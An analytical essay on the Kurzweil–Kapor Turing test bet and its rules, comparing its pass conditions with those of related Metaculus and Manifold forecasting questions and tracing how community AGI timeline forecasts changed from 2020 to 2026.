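# The Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test bet and the Metaculus questions about it

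## The 2002 bet and the rules of its Turing test

In April 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. In a Turing test, judges converse by text with humans and a machine and try to tell which is which. The test can be easy or very hard, depending on how long the conversations last, who the judges are and what counts as fooling them. The wager (the Long Bet) is worth studying largely for its written rules, which cover most of these details.

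The idea of such a test goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which replaced the question of whether machines can think with a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator tries to work out from typed answers which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, and the interrogator may raise any subject. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. These details were part of a forecast, and he never fixed a length for the test or a standard for its judges.

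Kurzweil and Kapor registered their wager with Long Bets, a service of the Long Now Foundation for public bets on the distant future. Stewart Brand, founder of the online community the Well, and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* devised the service. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) presented its first wagers in *Wired*. The odds on Long Bets are always even, and there are no partial wins. The foundation treats the stakes as a donation and invests them. It keeps half of the growth and gives the rest, along with the stakes, to the winner's chosen charity. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) gives the stakes as $20,000, while *Wanna Bet?* lists $10,000, so each man apparently put in $10,000. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

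The size of the stake is a poor gauge of how sure either man was, because at even odds each only had to think he was more likely than not to win. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the essayist Gwern guesses that the fund earns 3% a year and a stock index 7%. He calculates that beyond about 18 years, even someone certain of winning would do more for the charity by investing privately and giving later. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet runs for 27 years, so at the same rates the winner's charity would end up with roughly 70% of what it would have received if the winner had invested his own stake in the index.

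The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, a site where anyone can make forecasts without staking anything. Users enter probabilities or, for questions about when something will happen, a spread of possible dates. The site combines these into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The main difference from a prediction market is that users don't buy or sell anything, though they do earn scores for accuracy. Administrators resolve each question by applying its written criteria. They can resolve it as ambiguous if the facts stay too unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. In May 2020, Barnett (2020) opened a Metaculus question about the Long Bet itself, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

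### What the two men argued

*Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor, 2002) begins with the breadth of the test. A judge can ask about art, science, personal history or friendship, and can use odd analogies to jump between them. Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a school admissions test or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy*, because those depend on storing and recalling facts, but he thought talking like a person was different. People have bodies, live in constant contact with their surroundings, and feel before they reason, and in his account emotion sets the limits of what a person can think. A computer has no senses or feelings, so a smart judge determined to expose it need only ask about experiences it never had.

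Kapor's second argument concerns learning. He took Kurzweil's plan to be that a machine would acquire its knowledge from scanned books and other print. But people learn mainly by experience, Kapor argued, and much of what they learn that way is tacit, meaning they know it but can't state it, so nobody has written it down. He argued that a machine that learned from print would resemble a savant, with enormous knowledge in some areas and strange gaps in others that the judge would find.

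Kapor also doubted that engineers could get round this by copying the brain. The brain works closely with the endocrine system, whose hormones regulate emotion, and in 2002 scientists understood little about how the two interact. He considered the description of thinking as "information processing" an assumption borrowed from the technology of the day, like earlier scientists' comparison of the brain to a telephone switchboard. He also pointed to programs of the 1950s that played checkers and proved geometry theorems, which had raised hopes that later work did not meet. In the 1980s, investors spent heavily on expert systems (programs built from rules that human specialists supply), but these proved brittle outside narrow domains.

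Kapor and Kurzweil's page for the bet includes a statement from each of them. In his, Kurzweil agreed that the test is hard. He said no set of tricks would get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence. His argument for 2029 has two parts, one about hardware and one about software.

To estimate the hardware needed to match the brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per connection per second. That gives 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach before 2020. He based this expectation on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits. Each time one technology reached its limits, another replaced it and growth remained exponential.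 If chips reached their limits too, he expected three-dimensional circuits to follow.

The software was the harder part, and Kurzweil proposed to develop it by reverse-engineering the brain, working out the methods of each region and rebuilding them. By his count, scientists had done this for two dozen of several hundred regions. He expected that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections from close by. He thought the initial design was manageable because the human genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, excluding repetition. The brain gets most of its complexity later, from contact with the world. An artificial brain would therefore also need an education, but it could learn far faster than a child, and once it had basic language it could read all of human literature and millions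 of websites.

Kurzweil (2002) answered Kapor point by point the same day, in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*. He argued that machines would have bodies, real or virtual, and that emotion would be the main target of the reverse-engineering because it is the most complex thing people do. He described the endocrine system as far simpler than the neural one and said it carries much less information. He also argued that whether a machine is really conscious does not matter to the bet, because the test measures performance, and a machine could build a model of itself and its relations to others without anyone settling the philosophical question. He agreed with Kapor about expert systems and added that no future AI would work that way.

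Kurzweil found the point about book learning the most compelling of Kapor's arguments, but his reply, that machines will learn from dealing with people directly and from watching human interaction over the web, is less developed than his others. He could have argued more strongly that the judge sees only text, so tacit knowledge can help a human candidate only where it leaves some trace in what the person types. Kapor needs those traces to be plain enough for a judge to spot, yet too faint in everything people have already written for a machine to pick up. That is possible, but Kapor did not argue for it. Language models, which learn mostly from text, have since passed shorter tests, as the title of Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* indicates. Their success is evidence against the strong form of Kapor's argument, but it also gives little support to Kurzweil's idea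 of scanning the brain from inside its capillaries.

Kurzweil conceded that, under the rules, a human candidate can talk about a real life, while the machine has to invent one and keep it consistent for hours, which most people could not do. He concluded that an AI would have to surpass human intelligence to pass for human, and wrote that this was what he was betting on.

### Who runs the test, and how

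Kurzweil drafted the rules in consultation with Kapor. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) begins by defining "human" and "computer". A human is a biological person as the term was understood in 2001, with no genetic enhancement beyond that year's level and no enhancement by machine intelligence, whether from an implant or an external computer. Read strictly, the ban on machine enhancement might disqualify anyone who habitually thinks with the help of software, but presumably the two men wanted to stop candidates and judges from getting such help during the test. A computer is any nonbiological intelligence, and it may contain emulated neurons but no living ones.

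A committee of three humans runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat or name a designee. If either is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone to represent his views as stated in his 2002 essay. These two members choose the third, and if they cannot agree, the foundation picks someone who can hold a middle position. Since the parties hold two of the seats, the third member may well settle any dispute, although the committee also devises its own procedure for breaking deadlocks. The committee writes the detailed instructions and chooses the equipment, mainly aiming to prevent cheating.

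Kurzweil, his designee, any other committee member or the foundation may call a test session. Whoever calls it selects or provides the computer, so Kapor could in principle enter a machine himself. A committee member or designee who calls a session before the final one in 2029 must also pay for it or raise the money. The foundation may refuse to hold more than two of these early sessions if it finds more too burdensome. The rules are written as though the final session will take place, and they exempt its caller from paying for it but don't specify who must pay instead.

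The committee appoints three judges and three foils, the human candidates who compete against the machine. The judges should not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours by instant message, which comes to eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. Turing's forecast assumed five minutes of questioning, whereas two hours gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer and press on it. The foils are instructed to respond in as human a way as they can. All candidates may lie, including by inventing a life history. Without this rule the machine could not answer a question about its childhood, but it also lets foils lie, so a dubious biography does not prove that a candidate is a machine.

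### What counts as a pass

After the interviews, each judge declares every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). Under *A Wager on the Turing Test*, the computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must have called it human, and its median rank across the three judges must equal or exceed those of at least two foils.

The rank condition is more forgiving than it sounds, as an invented set of rankings makes clear.

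| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The computer passes this condition because its median rank ties with those of foils B and C, although no judge ranked it first and the third judge thought it the least human of the four. If the bettors had chosen means instead of medians, it would have failed, because its mean rank of 2 equals B's but is below C's 2.33 and A's 3.67.

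A computer with a median rank of 3 or 4 always passes. A foil would need a median of 4 to finish above it, which takes at least two 4s, and the three judges have only three 4s to give, so at most one foil can do this. A computer with a median of 1 always fails, because it has received at least two of the three 1s, so every foil must have a higher median. If the computer's median is 2, the outcome depends on how the judges distribute their ranks among the foils.

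By the same counting, even a machine that impersonates humans perfectly would often fail. The judges would be ranking the four candidates at random, so the machine's median rank would be 3 or 4 half the time, which meets the rank condition outright. A median of 2 is sometimes enough, and those cases add another sixteenth. The machine therefore meets the condition in 9 trials out of 16, about 56%, and fails the other 44% by chance.

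The rules do not require a judge's verdicts to match the ranking, or require the judge to call exactly one candidate a machine. A judge who believes all four are human must still rank one of them last. How often that happens will depend on the committee's instructions, especially on whether judges know that each group contains one computer.

### What the rules leave open

The largest gap in the rules is the lack of a method for combining trials into a result for the session. *A Wager on the Turing Test* requires at least three trials per session, but its two pass conditions cover only the votes of three judges after a single set of interviews. On the most literal reading, one successful trial wins the bet. But then the three-trial minimum would only give the machine extra chances, and it would be odd for Kapor to have accepted that. Requiring success in a majority of trials seems a natural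 reading, and the rules could conceivably require success in all of them.

Suppose each of the three judges independently calls the computer human with probability p. Exactly two do so with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three do so with probability p³. The chance of meeting the first condition in one trial is the sum of these, 3p² − 2p³. The table applies this formula to a session of three independent trials.

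| Chance p that a judge calls the computer human | One trial | Session, if one trial is enough | Session, if two must succeed | Session, if all three must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 52% | 12% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 99% | 88% | 48% |

At p = 0.3, a machine that seven judges in ten would catch has a slightly better than even chance of passing under one reading of the rules and almost no chance under another. These figures ignore the rank condition, which can only lower them. They also assume that the judges' verdicts are independent, but real judges who face the same machine will tend to be fooled, or not, by the same things. That would bring the chances under the three readings closer together.

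The rank condition makes the strictest reading hard to defend. If the perfect impersonator has a 9 in 16 chance of meeting that condition in each trial, it has only an 18% chance of meeting it in three trials in a row. Kurzweil and Kapor are unlikely to have wanted a test that a flawless machine would usually fail.

Repeated sessions raise a similar difficulty, because a failed session does not end the bet and Kurzweil can call another if he finds the money. With two early sessions and the final one, three trials in each, and p still at 0.3, the chance that at least one session meets the first condition is about 89% if one trial must succeed, 32% if two must and 3% if all three must. Kapor cannot win early, since no failure is final before the deadline.

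The rules also leave the choice of judges to the committee's best judgment and set no standard of skill or knowledge of AI. Kapor, however, assumes in his essay a smart judge intent on exposing the machine, and Kurzweil assumes in his a competent one. It is also unclear whether the same judges and foils serve in all three trials. If they do, each judge will spend 24 hours in conversation and may learn to recognise the candidates by their style.

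The committee could fill these gaps under its power to supply whatever details a session needs. The general rules are harder to change. *A Wager on the Turing Test* allows this only if Kurzweil and Kapor agree, or if the committee decides when one of them is unavailable. Either way, the change must rest on one of four grounds: the rules are inconsistent, depart from Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence, are unfair, or cannot feasibly be carried out. The lack of a rule for combining trials might qualify as an inconsistency or as unfair. The general terms of Long Bets also let the bettors bypass the whole procedure, since a bet ends once both, if still alive, agree on who won. Otherwise the foundation decides.

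The deadline favours Kapor. The formal prediction is that no computer will have passed the test "by 2029", which the rules define as the end of that year. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before then. Otherwise Kapor wins, even if a capable machine exists but nobody has tested it.

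## What the Metaculus questions require

Barnett's question about the bet also depends on an actual session. Its title refers to an AI completing the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager before 2030, so under that wording, passing anyone else's experiment, however demanding, would not resolve it Yes. It is less clear how the question would resolve if Kapor conceded. The two men can settle by agreement, so Kapor could give up after seeing an impressive machine, and Kurzweil would win without any computer having been interviewed.

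Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events, has a similar question with a clearer rule. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves Yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil won, and No if it announces that Kapor won. If Kapor conceded, the Manifold question would resolve Yes once the foundation announced Kurzweil's win. The Metaculus question, read literally, would resolve No because no AI had completed the test, though the administrators might annul it instead. If nobody holds a session and nobody concedes, Kapor wins at the deadline and both questions should resolve No.

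Some traders think the bet could end in a concession. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on high-quality Turing tests in general, one trader called a concession the best chance of resolving any of these questions. Another replied that either man might concede. Kurzweil might concede because no developer would train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, and Kapor might because he had come to believe that AIs were smart enough to pass if trained to lie that well.

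### The date question

Anyone can hold the test that settles the date question. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) opened on 19 July 2022 and can stay open until 2100. Barnett, who wrote the question, quoted its criteria in full in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*. He recommended them as a clearer definition of AGI than an older one of his that the post had cited.

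The criteria allow a Turing test in any format and any media, so long as the participants can use natural language. The test must also be:

- long, meaning that the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours;
- informed, meaning that every judge and every foil has an expert-level understanding of current AI and of the ways it fails;
- adversarial, meaning that the judges do their honest best to unmask the AI and the foils do their honest best to show that they are human.

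The AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the foils. The question then resolves to the date when someone publishes a credible document reporting the pass, which may be well after the test. Metaculus administrators decide whether a test was well designed and will try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules.

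The Long Bet requires each interview to last two hours, but the Metaculus definition of "long" doesn't clearly do so. An AI that talks to eight judges in a row for fifteen minutes each has arguably communicated with judges for two consecutive hours, although no judge had time to press it very far. An administrator could still reject such a test as badly designed.

The expertise requirement is much stricter than anything in the Long Bet, whose committee can appoint anyone it likes. It also applies to the foils, which probably matters a good deal, because a foil who knows what machines do badly can deliberately do it well. Still, knowing about AI doesn't make someone practised at identifying it. Another commenter on the same LessWrong post wanted judges with a decent record in earlier Turing tests, and wanted them to have more than two hours.

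### Stricter judges, lower bar

Barnett illustrates the pass threshold with an example that has five human foils. The AI passes if at least half of the judges pick one of the humans as their single best guess for the impostor, because each of those judges has in effect placed the AI above one of the five foils.

Suppose four judges each rank all six candidates, and two of them spot the AI and put it last. The other two also suspect it, but each finds one of the foils even stranger and puts the AI second to last. The AI passes, even if all four judges would have said it was probably a machine. It would have failed the Long Bet's test, where two of three judges must call the computer human.

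The ranking thresholds differ as well. With the Long Bet's three judges and three foils, the date question would require two judges to rank the AI above at least one foil, which means a median rank of 2 or better. In the Long Bet, a median of 2 is usually too low. A perfect impersonator would clear the date question's threshold 84% of the time, against 56% for the Long Bet's rank condition. With five foils, its chance on the date question rises to 93%. Five is the most favourable number for the machine, because with six foils, 20% of them is more than one person and the AI has to beat two.

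A low threshold makes some sense with judges this strong. If experts can reliably find a machine's flaws, nearly all of them will rank it last, and it will fail under almost any rule. The threshold matters mainly for a machine that experts catch only some of the time, and Barnett's rule is generous to such a machine. The rule also makes the result sensitive to the choice of human foils, since one awkward or careless foil could give the AI the single victory it needs with every judge.

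### The weak AGI question and the Loebner Prize

The weak AGI question opened in January 2020 and concerns the first "weakly general" AI system. According to Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a single system must meet four criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person should find easy. It must reliably pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. It must score at least 90% on a Winograd-type test, which requires common sense to work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, working from images of the pages. Finally, it must explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

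The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test contest. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1993) harshly criticised the first contest, arguing that it had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that the technology of the time was not ready for it. Stern (2005) noted in *It's That Time of Year Again* that the organisers were offering $25,000 for the silver medal that year, the contest's fifteenth. He expected them to hand out only the usual $3,000, since he believed no entrant had ever got beyond bronze.

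*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a LessWrong post from 2023, describes the format up to 2018. Programs first answered 20 fixed questions with no follow-up. Four programs reached the finals, where they faced four judges and four human foils over four rounds. In each round, each judge had 25 minutes to question one program and one human by instant message. A program that fooled half of the judges won silver. According to the post, even a perfect program would probably sometimes lose by chance. If fooling half means fooling at least two of the four judges, and each judge guesses at random, it would lose 5 times in 16, or 31% of the time.

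The chatbot Mitsuku won bronze in 2018 without coming near the silver standard. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, in a very different format without judges, and then ended it. The weak AGI question can still be resolved because it requires only a test of the same type. A separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, depended on the prize itself, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous. Annulling it might have been more appropriate, since nobody disputes that the contest is over.

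Forecasters on the weak AGI question therefore have to guess what the administrators will accept as a Loebner-type test. The criterion links to another Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which might have provided a precedent. But as of December 2024, that question had closed to new forecasts and had not been resolved.

A developer may not need to hold such a test. The weak AGI question can resolve on a direct demonstration or on a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers that the system could meet the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle it by majority vote.

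### The strong AGI question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened seven months later with harder tasks, which only some humans need to be able to do. Manifold's question of the same name mirrors it and gives its criteria in full. The system must "reliably pass" a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions. It must score at least 75% on every subject and at least 90% on average in a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark on its first attempt.

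"Adversarial" describes only the judges, who have instructions to unmask the computer and to ask interesting, difficult questions that favour the humans. The criteria don't specify who the judges should be, how many there are or how many of them the AI must fool. A single demonstration is enough, which seems inconsistent with "reliably". A machine that passes only three tests in ten has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and the criteria don't require a developer to report the other four. The administrators could allow for this when they judge whether the test was well designed.

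The question resolves at the earliest of three events: a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. In the weak AGI question, the vote is used only to settle disputes. Both questions also require a single unified system, to rule out a combination of four specialised programs. The system should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on a test problem or report on its progress during the game or the model-building.

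| | Bet question | Date question | Weak AGI question | Strong AGI question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours per interview | At least two consecutive hours | 25-minute rounds in the Loebner finals | Two hours |
| Media | Text | Any, including natural language | Text in the Loebner finals | Text, images and audio |
| Judges' expertise | No set standard | Experts on AI and its failures, like the foils | No set standard | No set standard |
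| Pass threshold | Two of three judges call the AI human, and its median rank equals or beats those of two foils | Half of the judges rate the AI above a fifth of the foils | Half of the judges fooled, for the silver medal | No set threshold |
| Who decides | The Long Bet's committee, then Metaculus | Metaculus administrators | Metaculus, with disputes going to the author and two experts | Metaculus administrators on the test's design; the author and two experts can also resolve the question by vote |

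### Does a Turing test belong in a definition of AGI?

In the date question's background text, part of which Manifold reproduces, Barnett argues that a test of this quality should be extremely hard for any AI without extensive knowledge of the world, mastery of language, common sense, great skill at deception and reasoning at least as good as a human's. This is plausible because judges are free to set any short task they know machines still do badly during the conversation. A commenter on *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, had in mind simple business tasks that an average person could do well in five minutes and language models could not. The commenter thought little of the weaker tests that models had passed, but considered the Metaculus version a very useful measure of when AGI arrives.

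*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* called the Turing test the hardest of the four weak AGI criteria because of this freedom, which makes it the only adversarial one. Developers can work on a fixed benchmark until they have solved its particular difficulties, but a judge who finds a weakness can keep asking about it. In 2023, the author guessed that a suitably trained GPT-4 could already answer the contest's 20 preliminary questions like a human, yet found that an unpractised judge could usually tell person from program after two minutes of free questioning. That is weak evidence about current models, but I see no reason why free questions would have stopped being harder for them than fixed ones.

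A Turing test can be hard to pass for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku, pointed out that a program that knows the exact population of Norway seems less human than one that says it has no idea. Commercial models also decline certain requests in a recognisable way, so a judge could make such a request to expose them. A developer could train both habits away, but this would make the model less useful or less safe.

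Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, ran into this problem when it estimated when AGI would arrive. It defined that moment as the development of a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts, where "top-5%" means better than 95% of the population at answering general and specific knowledge questions. At least half of the judges had to rate the AI as more human than a third of the foils, so with five foils it would have to beat two, whereas Barnett requires it to beat one. Because the foils can consult experts, wide knowledge no longer marks a candidate as a machine, and the test depends more on ability and less on feigned ignorance.

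Samotsvety conceded that people might still be able to tell an AI from a human long after the AI's capabilities and economic value had become very high. It told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition and ignore awkward edge cases. That was sensible if the aim was to forecast powerful AI, but it means that no Turing test result can clearly show whether the forecasts were right.

Nuño Sempere, who took part in the exercise, developed the objection the same day in a short essay, *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* (Sempere, 2023). The title refers to the interrogation that exposes androids in the film *Blade Runner*. Sempere listed quirks that might give a language model away, including bland speech, pet phrases, ignorance of recent news and a poor grasp of things people seldom discuss, such as shame. He argued that such quirks need not make a system less useful. The image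 generator DALL-E 2, for example, was known for botching teeth and lettering, but he had used it to put a white shirt under his jacket in a photograph and liked the result enough to use it on social media.

I find this a convincing objection to using the test to date economic change. It mostly doesn't affect Barnett's argument, because he claims that an AI must have broad abilities to pass, which can be true even if an AI with broad abilities may fail, as Sempere argues.

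Even that claim has limits, because two hours is short. *A Definition of AGI* proposes a standard without a Turing test, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores models on ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, and long-term memory storage is among the worst deficits. A two-hour conversation hardly tests that ability, so an AI could pass and still be unable to learn a job over several months. Cost or regulation could also keep a machine that passes from having much economic effect.

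Ng (2026), in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, would keep the free questioning to probe generality, but would have the machine do useful work instead of fooling judges. He argues that the public takes AGI to mean computers that can do most or all knowledge work. His proposal addresses Sempere's objection fairly directly. On the other hand, *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* criticizes most proposed tests of AGI for excluding the vast majority of humans, but exempts Turing's. Nearly anyone can pass for human, whereas few people could meet the strong AGI question's programming criterion.

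Philosophers have long objected that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. Commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which discussed an argument that AGI had already arrived, Patrick Lin called the argument's apparent reliance on behaviourism and the Turing test "a huge liability". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that people who agree that language models have passed the test still disagree about whether the models are intelligent. A forecasting question does not have to settle this dispute, because it must resolve on something people can observe.

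Each of the two AGI questions requires one system to meet all four criteria, so the Turing test will delay resolution if it is the last one met. A developer whose system had met the other three could meet the Turing test criterion by building a version that pretends to be human, or by stating credibly that its system would pass, but it may have little commercial reason to do either.

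## The forecasts and how to read them

On 30 October 2025, the community prediction on Barnett's bet question was 85%, from 525 forecasters. On his date question, the median forecast was 10 May 2029, from 175 forecasters. They gave a 50% chance that an AI would first pass between November 2026 and October 2033, a 25% chance that one would pass earlier, and a 25% chance that none would pass until later.

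Both forecasts were once more optimistic. When a Manifold user created the *AGI When?* market, in 2024 or earlier, the bet question stood at about 88% and the date question's median was July 2028, according to Manifold's description of the market. By October 2025 the bet question had fallen to about 85% and the date question's median had moved to May 2029. The October figures predate 2026, when forecasts of AGI moved much earlier.

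### The AGI dates since 2020

The two AGI questions attract many more forecasters, with about 1,800 on the weak one and 1,900 on the strong one by the second half of 2026. Their medians have also moved much further. In February 2021, Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* gave the weak AGI median as 2036. In mid-2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported it as January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020. The March 2026 figures below come from Longterm Wiki, a reference site that stores copies of the pages it cites. Brackets show the middle half of a forecast.

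| Date of forecast | Weak AGI median | Strong AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | |
| February 2021 | 2036 | |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 (October 2026–April 2038) |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (December 2025–May 2030) | |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028–June 2045) |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 |
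| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026–March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029–June 2041) |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026–November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028–October 2036) |
| Early December 2026 | | 15 April 2030 |

In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' strong AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), was 4 April 2030. By October 2025 it had moved to June 2033, but in early December 2026 it was 15 April 2030. That is almost the same date as 22 months earlier, but the expected wait has fallen from just over five years to less than three and a half.

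### Why the weak date slipped

Between October 2025 and the newest date with a figure for both questions, the median forecasts for weak and strong AGI both moved earlier, the weak one by six weeks and the strong one by more than two and a half years. They seem to move in opposite directions when the weak AGI forecasts up to June 2026 are compared with the strong AGI forecasts up to December, but much of that contrast comes from the difference in periods.

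The two medians did diverge between October 2025 and June 2026, when the weak one moved eight months later and the strong one four months earlier. The strong median's change is too small to need an explanation. It was April 2033 in late February, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, then August 2032 in March and February 2033 by June.

The passage of time alone could explain why the median date for weakly general AI moved later. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 28 December 2025. It did not, and removing that 25% puts the new median at the old forecast's 62.5th percentile. If the probability between the old median and the upper quartile was evenly spread, that point falls in early November 2028. The actual median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028, so forecasters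 had moved it back by less than this calculation implies.

The strong AGI question had much less near-term probability to lose, since its lower quartile in October 2025 was October 2028. Mildly encouraging news about AI could therefore have left the strong median roughly in place while the weak one moved later. This is a conjecture, because the medians don't show why forecasters changed their numbers. Some may have moved the weak date later because nobody was organising a Loebner-type test.

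The evidence for a real change of opinion is better later in 2026, when both Metaculus medians moved to earlier dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* follows individuals who made at least two forecasts. Most moved to later dates during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. In AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their medians about a year and a half earlier for an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most underestimated the pace of progress. The Metaculus medians moved several months after the individual forecasters did.

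*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* also warns that an aggregate can shift merely because different people are forecasting. The weak AGI question gained perhaps a hundred forecasters after June 2026, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so newcomers may have caused part of the change.

Metaculus users can propose "key factors" for a forecast and vote on them, but these lists are a poor guide to forecasters' reasons. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded 84 votes for a Chinese war with Taiwan, which was labelled "Earlier". A collapse in funding for AI companies had the same label, while reliable AI agents were labelled "later". The labels may be backwards. On the weak AGI question, a joke about an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna collected 22 votes. A more informative entry, on the strong AGI question in December 2026, links to a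 November post by AI Futures predicting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. If Metaculus users are influenced by AI Futures, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

### Two answers about 2029

The date question also implies a chance of a pass by the end of 2029, the deadline of the Long Bet. In October 2025 its median was less than eight months before the deadline, and its upper quartile was more than four years after the median. The chance of a pass before 2030 was therefore between 50% and 75%, and it must have been near the bottom of that range. Spreading the probability evenly between the median and the upper quartile gives 54%, and extending the faster pace of the period before the median gives 56%. Forecasters on the bet question, however, gave 85%.

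The questions require different tests, so 85% and 55% could both be right. If they are, then in at least 35% of the cases where a computer passes the Long Bet's test, no AI will have passed the date question's test by the same deadline. That could happen because the bet's committee can choose judges who know little about AI. The bet's rules also provide for a final session in 2029, whereas nobody is obliged to recruit the AI experts that the date question requires as both judges and foils. A session held late in 2029 might also not be reported until 2030, too late to meet that deadline on the date question.

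Other differences have the opposite effect. The date question has a lower pass threshold and accepts a test organised by anyone. The bet's committee could also appoint experts on both sides, in which case a single session might settle both questions. The differences in criteria probably explain some of the 30-point gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

The forecasters also differ, since at least 350 people answered the bet question but not the date question. They may be more optimistic, or may have thought less about who would run the test. The public totals don't show how the people who answered both questions reconciled their answers.

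Some of the forecasts may also be stale. The median on Metaculus's date question was 10 March 2029 in August 2025, 11 April 2029 in September and 10 May 2029 in October, while the number of forecasters rose from 174 to 175. This shift of about a month every month suggests that a few active users kept moving their dates later while most left their old forecasts in place. Barnett's figures for the bet question in September were 524 forecasters and the same 85%. Giving recent forecasts more weight helps only if there are enough of them.

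Outdated forecasts are unlikely to be the main cause, though, because the gap is old. When the bet question stood at 88%, the date question's median was only 18 months before the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with an 88% chance of a pass by the deadline. The mismatch seems to come mostly from how people approach the two questions. A forecaster who has to spread probability over many years may leave more room for delay than one who gives a single probability for a yes-or-no question about 2029.

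### What the strong AGI forecast implies

The strong AGI question requires a system to meet four criteria, one of which is a Turing test. The chance that an AI has met the Turing test criterion by any given date is therefore at least as high as the chance that the whole question has resolved by then. The December 2026 median for the question is 15 April 2030, which implies at least a 50% chance that an AI will have met the Turing test criterion by that date.

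The same reasoning gives a minimum probability for the end of 2029. If probability is spread evenly between the quartiles and the median, that minimum is about 32% in the October 2025 forecast and about 42% in the forecast from between July and October 2026. By December 2026 the median was three and a half months after the deadline, so the minimum was probably a little under 50%.

A minimum of 32% was easily compatible with the date question's 55% in October 2025, but a minimum near 50% is much closer to that figure. If the date question were still at 55%, forecasters would be giving an AI that passes a demanding Turing test only slightly better odds than one that also assembles a model car, answers exam questions and writes programs. That would make sense only if the other criteria caused almost no delay or if the date question's test were much less likely to take place.

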